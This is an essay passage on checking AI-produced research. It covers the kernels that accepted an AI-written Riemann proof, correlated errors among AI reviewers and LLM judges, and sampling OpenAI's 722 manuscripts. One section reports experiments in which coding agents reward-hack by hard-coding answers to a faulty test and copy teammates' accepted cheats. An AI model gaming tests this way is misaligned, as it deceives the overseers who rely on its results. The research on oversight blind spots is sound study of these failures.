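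Some of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof have little in common as programs. The official kernel is written in C++ and nanoda in Rust. In a Chinese news article, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) mentions others in C# and Java. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean itself, but it follows the official kernel closely, so a mistake in the design of one could easily be in the other. All of them implement the same logic, so if Lean's rules allowed someone to prove a falsehood, even a perfectly written kernel would accept the proof.

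A checker called con-leche addresses that shared risk. Claude wrote it under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, who works for the organization that develops Lean (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude also wrote a formal proof that con-leche is consistent, which means that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts holds in some collection of sets. No collection of sets makes 0 equal to 1, so con-leche can't accept a proof that 0 equals 1.

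The guarantee rests on the assumption that set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians accept. It covers con-leche's checking method but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's too. But con-ron gives little extra protection against a mistake in the consistency proof, since it relies on the same proof.

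The checks are also somewhat circular. Claude wrote the Riemann proof, a checker that accepted it (con-leche), and the proof that con-leche is consistent. Copies of a model can make the same mistakes. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so con-leche's guarantee depends partly on the program it was meant to back up.

Even so, it would have been hard for a false proof to pass. It would have had to exploit a fault in con-leche, and Lean's kernel would have had to wrongly accept the consistency proof that rules out such faults. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, none of which relies on con-leche, would also have had to accept the false proof. Circularity would be a serious problem if con-leche were the only checker, but as one of several, it adds protection against faults in Lean's logic without weakening the others.

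### Earlier proofs that needed a computer

Mathematicians have relied on computers for parts of proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a program to check each arrangement and show that this map could not contain it.

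Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture worked in a similar way. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales reduced it to a large number of calculations and, with his student Samuel Ferguson, wrote programs to do them. After several years' work, the journal's referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was right but could not check all the computer calculations.

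Nobody could follow every calculation in the computer proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, so both caused some unease. But the authors had written the programs themselves, and could explain why the proof needed each calculation and what it would mean if one failed. A sceptic knew what the programs had to do, so she could write her own to do the same. People had understood both arguments for years before anyone turned them into formal proofs, in 2005 and 2014 respectively.

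With the Riemann hypothesis, this order was reversed and the formal proof came first. No person had chosen its 819,000 lemmas or could say what most of them were for. The programs that people understood were the kernels, which have nothing to do with prime numbers. People were more certain that the proof was correct than Hales's referees had been of his, though they understood much less of it.

### Two AI proofs that people worked through

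Two other results from the same autumn show that AI authorship was not why the proof was hard to understand. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published the first, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between each pair of *n* places. The best earlier methods took roughly *n*² and *n*³ steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower those exponents. The new methods lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

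An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Their work was not aimed at faster software. For a million numbers, the new exponent reduces the 3SUM work by a factor of

1,000,000^(2 − 1.9992) ≈ 1.01,

or about 1 per cent, before allowing for the method's overheads. The interest of the result is that a barrier many people had relied on does not exist, and a computer scientist needs to know how the proof gets past it to judge what else might fall. Two people now understand the argument well enough to have improved it, and they answer for the paper, so the rule holds.

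The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the other result, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, in early November 2026. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer. The company's research system, which also used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has checked the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported that experts had also gone through it and understood it.

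Length likely explains why people could answer for two of the proofs but not the third. A few experts can work through an ordinary paper in days or weeks, but no group could have read the third proof's 17 million lines before the rest of the world wanted to know whether the theorem was true. The type of author doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic models produced all three proofs.

### The effort to understand it

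People began trying to understand the proof as soon as it appeared. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into fourteen components and describes it in three stages:

1. A certain sum over the primes, adjusted so that its expected value is taken out, stays below a ceiling throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The ceiling at *x* grows only slightly faster than √*x*.
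2. A zero to the right of the line would make the sum too large for that ceiling.
3. The non-trivial zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line. If there are none to its right, there are none to its left either.

In the second stage, a zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing up and down by an amount that grows like *x*⁰·⁶. At *x* = 10³⁰ that is 10¹⁸, a thousand times √*x*, so the sum would eventually exceed the ceiling. Mathematicians already understood stages like the second and third well. The difficulty is in the first, which uses the theta lifts and several other advanced theories.

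Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written the longest guide, with the help of three AI systems. He posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages the day after that. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound, and some facts about Dirichlet characters. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and marks where it relies on the Lean code. It is not yet a proof that someone could read instead of the code, but it splits the problem into smaller ones that specialists can divide among themselves.

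Another group, made up of volunteers, tried to shrink the code by writing a program to delete everything the theorems didn't need. The program could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Jay reports that the final argument uses only 6.6 per cent of the code and that the rest builds tools, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked.

Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version of the proof in two editions. The readable one has about 300,000 lines of code and a reading guide. The compact one has about 76,000 lines and compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, compared with 21 hours on a powerful rented machine for the original. Rubinstein found that the new version's five theorems are identical to Alpöge's. By the next day, six kernels had accepted the new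 version, including the slow ones that were still running when the community first announced its verdict.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to about 1,300 printed pages, but that estimate relies on Alpöge's joke figure. The real figure would put it closer to 300. Neither estimate is reliable, because compact code packs more into each line. But even the larger one is close to the 1,221 pages of Aschbacher and Smith's proof of the quasithin case, which human specialists wrote and others can read.

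By the end of November there was also a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that lists the steps it still assumes without proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes both. AI systems did much of the drafting, so these guides could contain mistakes, and no kernel checks an explanation in English. If a guide misdescribes a lemma, the theorem is still true, but readers will misunderstand part of why it is true.

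### Must a proof be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that a release like Alpöge's does what mathematicians want from a proof. They argue that proofs are valuable because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede argue that this requires a proof to be intelligible and to be something that mathematicians can share and discuss, and a release of seventeen million uncommented lines meets neither requirement.

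Alpöge's code is plainly a proof under Hilbert's definition, but that only shows that the word "proof" has two meanings. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) cites the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, and a definition won't persuade someone who agrees with him.

A better reply draws on the standard explanation of why ordinary proofs work, which De Toffoli and Duede themselves report. On this account, an ordinary proof establishes its theorem, despite its gaps and unstated assumptions, because someone could in principle turn it into a formal proof. If an intelligible proof is convincing for that reason, it would be strange if the formal proof itself were less convincing about whether the theorem is true.

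The formal proof also relies fairly little on other people's word. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can download Alpöge's exported proof and run con-leche on it in a few minutes, without trusting him or Claude. They do have to trust the checker and their computer, much as an astronomer trusts a telescope. De Toffoli and Duede could rightly object that running a program is not the same as grasping a reason. But a mathematician who wanted to check the classification of finite simple groups without help in 1985 would have needed several years, and would then have found a large piece of it missing.

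A second claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on the same day, is a clearer example of the same point. IANS (2026) presented the two as a rare contest between AI-assisted and human mathematics. Alessandro Masullo wrote all 940 pages himself, in the usual language of mathematics, and was available to answer questions. About ninety people and their AI agents translated the manuscript into Lean and, McBurnett reports, found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, so it assumes what it sets out to prove. People could share and discuss Masullo's manuscript, which helped them find its errors, but it did not prove the theorem.

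So mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true without an intelligible proof, but De Toffoli and Duede have a strong case that they need one to know why. Buzzard said after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that the most valuable part of mathematics is finding the right proof of a result, which is seldom the first one. On that view, Alpöge and Claude have left most of the valuable work to be done. The lack of a readable account didn't stop others from building on their proof, however. Within ten days, Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related functions, assuming three published theorems that it had not formalized.

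The objection is also right about what happens when a reader questions the person responsible. On the day of the release, Alpöge was in some ways like Ruth in the lake survey, who signed for code she couldn't read. When a reader asked Ruth about the 212 discarded fish, she had nothing to offer. If a reader had asked Alpöge about an obscure lemma, he might not have been able to give a reason for it either, but he could have handed over a proof that the reader could check that afternoon.

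## Copies checking copies: how far AI errors coincide

A proof kernel can check a lemma without being prone to the same errors as the AI system that wrote it, but most parts of scientific results have no such checker. When a team has more AI-made code and analysis than people can read, the easiest option is to have another AI system review it, often a copy of the model that did the work. This review protects the result less if the copies' errors are correlated, meaning that they coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

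Correlated errors can put the same mistake into several parts of a result, and they can also cause a checker to miss it. Suppose copies of one model replace Ruth and Karim in the lake survey. The thermometers failed on some days and left blank entries, and the model tends to treat a blank as 0 °C. The copy that writes Ruth's code does this when it matches catches to temperatures, and the copy that does Karim's statistics does it again when it averages the summer. The same mistake is now in two parts of the survey, much as a sign error spread to three papers in a collection of 722 mathematics manuscripts from OpenAI. A third copy then reviews Ruth's code and passes the line that turns blanks into zeros, because it would have written the same line.

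A shared misconception makes errors occur together, but not necessarily more often. Say a result has 100 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one part is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the only source of error is a single misconception that ruins either all the parts or none, that chance is 1 per cent. Shared misconceptions could therefore be an advantage in a proof that needs every lemma. But they also make mistakes harder to find, because scientists often discover a mistake when two parts disagree, and parts with the same mistake don't. A checker's blind spot also hides mistakes, but it doesn't make the whole result more likely to be right.

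### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before AI systems could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence problem, which was to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.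 Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Let *P*₀ be the chance that no program fails on a given input and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates as if they were independent. The expected number of joint failures is then

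1,000,000 × (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁) ≈ 126,

so the real number was about ten times too high. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One pair shows how strong the dependence could be. A program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. At those rates, independent programs would probably never have failed together in a million tests. The Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs that defeated the Virginia one.

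About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. They suggested, as one possible reason, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

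Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of inaccuracies. But the original paper had only warned that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and did not call them useless.

### The same problem with AI programmers

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input trial, 27 of those 48 never failed, a much better record than the students'. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

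That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students, but it doesn't show that the AI programs are more independent, because the count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which sixteen do. Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs and found 121 pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Only 21 programs failed at all, so 16 of them must have shared one set of failures and two others another, since no other grouping gives 121 pairs. The 1986 experiment also had 21 programs that failed at least once, but no two failed the same number of times, so no two had identical failures.

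The most common mistake concerned a condition that asks whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the permitted radius is 3, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in work from different developers' models, but none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

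Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million, and the average majority vote of three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. A vote among three of the 16 identical failures would not help, since all three would be wrong on the same inputs.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

A single specification may contain an unusual trap, so researchers have also compared models across thousands of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions in another collection. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right.

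In the smaller group of models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would have chosen the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 per cent of the time. In the larger group, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99.8 per cent of the questions that both missed.

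Some of this agreement may be harmless. A wrong option can be plausible enough to mislead people and models alike. And if the answer key is wrong, the best models may all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

The results are more worrying when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts the wrong answers it would have given. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this blind spot in more detail. They started from a measure of similarity that allows for chance:

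similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of questions. If they instead do so on 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The study's version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

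Nine models then graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for how accurate those models were. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

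Goel and his colleagues also grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this still holds for newer models, the overlap will be greatest among those a research team would most want to use.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) set a task closer to real research than multiple-choice questions. They gave 150 agents, each running one of two Claude models, the same ten years of stock-market data and six questions to answer. When the agents estimated how fast trading volume had grown, the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

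Neither choice is an error, but agreement between analyses can mislead. A hundred analyses that all count dollars will agree closely, whether or not dollars were the right thing to count. The two Claude models preferred different methods, so using only one of them would have hidden some of the disagreement.

### Why adding copies stops helping

As with the kernels that checked the Riemann proof, adding checkers doesn't protect against a fault that they all share. Suppose each of *n* checkers misses an error with probability *p*, and a share *b* of those misses is common to all of them. Instead of *p*ⁿ, the chance that they all miss the error is then about

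*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ.

The term *bp* covers errors in the shared blind spot, and the other term covers errors that every checker happens to miss for separate reasons. With *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.030 |

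The third checker hardly helps, and adding more copies can't bring the chance that they all miss a given error below 3 per cent. In a proof with 1,000 lemmas, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, three independent checkers would leave about a 1 per cent chance that at least one wrong lemma goes undetected, compared with about 26 per cent for three copies with this blind spot.

Adding a mediocre checker with different weaknesses can reduce missed errors more than adding any number of good copies. If an AI checker misses 10% of errors and a person independently misses 20%, both miss only 2% (0.1 × 0.2). Adding copies of the AI that miss the same errors would leave the rate at 10%.

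Engineers use the same formula for backup equipment, where they call *b* the beta factor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI auditors and puts *b* at roughly 0.46. Under an international safety standard, the expected range for electronic systems of diverse design is 0.005 to 0.05. The 0.46 figure is only indicative, because it comes from models grading text, not auditing research.

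That estimate rests on a panel of nine judges from seven model families, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found to be worth about two independent judges. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

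Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

Even without sharing the producer's blind spots, a checker can miss errors because it is lax or because the errors are too subtle for it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that a fixed checker missed more of a model's errors as the model became more capable, and attributes this to the errors' subtlety. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers give a checker wrong answers from several models, including itself, without revealing which model produced each one. A lax checker will accept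 wrong answers from every model. If it accepts its own more often than other models', after adjusting for how convincing each model's errors are in general, some aspect of its resemblance to the producer explains the difference.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The formula treats *b* as fixed, but the overlap can grow while agents work if they can read one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Each agent also had instructions not to tailor its code to the tests, and to report a task it couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer.

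Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' code without labels. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

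Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The reviewer ran the same model as the cheaters and still rejected almost all the cheats, so copies don't share every blind spot. A reviewer can look for a cheat because it breaks a written rule, whereas the third copy in the lake survey had no rule about checking for blanks that had become zeros.

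Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. But 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted.

These rates all come from programming problems. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat. In the network experiments, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

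Agents can also copy legitimate work. In the stock-market study, written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of estimates. When the agents read the five top-rated reports, the spread collapsed, and Gao and Xiao concluded that this was largely imitation. In trial runs, agents had found and copied one another's files until the researchers isolated them. A team whose AI analysts all agree should find out what the analysts could read before they answered.

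### Whether people's errors overlap less

Human specialists also share textbooks, teachers and mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students are good evidence, as is the false assertion in Walter's 1986 proof, which expert readers missed for forty years. Shared errors make AI systems worse checkers than people only if AI systems share more of them than people do, so someone has to measure both.

In the missile study, the AI programs' failures were much more alike than the human programs' failures. The agents in the stock-market study also used a narrower range of methods than 164 human teams had used on a similar task. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice as many as the AI panels. But Kohli's comparison favours people, because the official answer to each question was whatever most of a hundred people had said. If most people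 made the same mistake, the scoring treated it as correct.

The gap between AI and human error correlations is larger in forecasting, but harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports that the errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50 per cent will both have an error of −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though they share no misconception. A high correlation may therefore partly reflect weak forecasting, and the human figures may come from better forecasters or a different calculation.

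Together, these comparisons suggest that AI systems' errors overlap more than people's do, but how much more is uncertain. None of them had human specialists and AI systems review the same scientific work and then counted the errors that members of each group missed in common.

### Making the checkers less alike

One remedy is to use models from different developers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and simulated majority votes among the solutions. Voting among five solutions from a mix of models raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent. Mixing models therefore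 helped, but coinciding errors still removed more than half of the possible improvement.

The evidence on reviewing is similar but weaker. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by it and one by an OpenAI model found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the OpenAI model, so the improvement may have come from the OpenAI model being a better reviewer.

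Results from panels of AI judges are less encouraging. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each consisted of judges from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

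AI models' errors seem to overlap less with people's than with one another's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Successes and failures correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, and at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. These figures don't measure how much people's errors overlapped with one another's, but they support having a person check what a model has already checked.

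Tools that are not AI systems, such as proof kernels, can help more because they need not make the same errors as a model. But a kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, so an error there can go unnoticed if copies of the model both write and review the statement. Having the model write the statement in two formal languages and comparing the versions can reduce that risk. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this with program specifications. Using two languages, rather than writing both versions in one, lowered the rate of shared errors from 25.2 to 21.9 per cent on one set of tasks and from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent on another.

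Experiments and outside records are also independent of a model's training. Newly measured protein structures exposed AlphaFold's mistakes, and official death counts exposed Surgisphere's. In the lake survey, anyone who had been swimming that July would doubt a water temperature of 0 °C. But someone still has to decide what to measure and how to analyse it. If copies of one model make all those decisions, their shared preferences can again affect the result, as with the choice to count dollars or shares.

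It is also hard to prove that any two checkers are independent. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when a system must almost never fail. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

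In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes giving a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He does not count the models' agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent. Their objections are still useful, since he can check each one on its merits whichever model raised it. He also wants independent audits to continue after a system has earned a good reputation, because it may perform differently after an update or on a new subject.

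## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: what spot-checking can show

When an AI system produces more research than people can read, they can still read a sample of it. Factory inspectors and tax auditors work this way, and the method should suit a large batch of papers from a single source. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. A day later it withdrew three of them because of one wrong sign, so we can calculate how likely a random sample would have been to find that error.

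### How much of the release a computer had checked

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, one for each problem on which it reported progress. OpenAI says the manuscripts fully solve 63 per cent of these problems and solve special cases of another 27 per cent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the first result to exclude zeros from a whole strip. It came six weeks before Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Another paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions.

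The published figures for how many papers have formal proofs differ mostly because they count different things. According to OpenAI's notes on the collection, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), roughly 42 per cent of the main results have been formalized in Lean, or about 156 of the 372. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give a figure of 162 machine-verified papers, which is close enough to 156 that they are probably counting main results too. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, counted the papers that came with any Lean code at all, which were around 45 per cent of the 722, or roughly 325. Both percentages can be right, because several papers can be grouped under one main result and a paper can come with code that doesn't prove its main result.

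Buzzard also looked at what the code proves. For about 38 of the release's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture, and OpenAI never said it was. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were unfinished.

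A hurried reader could easily mistake the presence of Lean code for a sign that a computer has checked the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes how code that compiles can also mislead, because its central theorem may depend, several steps back, on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or the code may prove something weaker than the paper does. Buzzard asks four questions about any formal proof, the first being whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. That question was still open for many papers in the release when he wrote in mid-November.

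### One wrong sign

The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that two other manuscripts used. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew all three.

A wrong sign can invalidate a proof because many proofs depend on two quantities cancelling. If a paper has 5 − 5 = 0 where the correct sign gives 5 + 5 = 10, any argument that relies on the zero fails. If a second paper uses that result, its proof can also be invalid, even if it adds no mistakes of its own.

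OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that the company repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one citation. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers that can't be fixed.

In mid-November Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals, or 0.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts. Including the 14 revised manuscripts raises the figure to 2.4 per cent. The error rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as an error, and anyone who samples the papers has to decide that in advance.

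In its instructions for checking proofs, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) defines a gap as critical if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader can't fill it by standard methods. An invalid appeal to symmetry or a missing case can be critical, but an obvious misprint or a few lines of omitted algebra is not. The sign error was critical because OpenAI couldn't repair the argument. Some of the 14 revisions may also have fixed critical errors, but the ones that clarified wording or added a citation presumably didn't. Below, a "flawed" paper is one with a critical error.

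### What a random sample would find

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the papers in a large collection are flawed, and that readers examine *n* of them at random. Each paper has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that the sample includes at least one flawed paper is about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a share *p* of the papers have a flaw and a reader notices only a fraction *d* of the flaws, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 papers is about 1 − (1 − *dp*)⁶⁰.

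| What is true of the 722 papers | What the sample of 60 has to do | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% are flawed | Expose at least one, with readers who catch every flaw | 95% |
| 5% are flawed | Expose at least one, with readers who catch half | 78% |
| Three are flawed | Include at least one of the three | 23% |
| The sign error began in one paper | Include that paper | 8% |

The third figure comes from an exact calculation, because with so few flawed papers it matters slightly that nobody reads the same paper twice. The sample misses all three if they are among the 662 papers left unread, and the chance of this is

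662/722 × 661/721 × 660/720 ≈ 0.77.

The 23 per cent figure overstates the chance of finding the error, because two of the three flawed papers failed only through a construction they borrowed from the third. A reader who drew one of those two and accepted the construction, as mathematicians usually accept a cited result, would have found nothing wrong. To be sure of seeing the sign error, she had to draw the paper in which it began, and the chance of that was 60/722, or about 8 per cent. She would have had to read 686 of the 722 papers to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

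Sampling is much better at ruling out a high error rate than at finding a rare error. If readers who catch every flaw find none in 60 papers, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3/60, or 5 per cent, by the same reasoning as for AlphaFold's track record. But 5 per cent of 722 is about 36 papers. If the readers catch only half of the flaws, there could be about 72 flawed papers even if they find none in the sample.

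There is also reason not to assume in advance that the rate of false results is low. The model failed, or made no progress worth reporting, on about 3,628 of the 4,000 problems. If it had instead produced a convincing but false proof on 1 per cent of these, and those proofs had passed OpenAI's own checks, about 36 of the 372 results would be false, or nearly 10 per cent. Even a model that rarely produces convincing false proofs can generate a noticeable share of false papers if it attempts thousands of problems and its developer publishes only the apparent successes. Outsiders can make this calculation because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried.

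### How many errors readers catch

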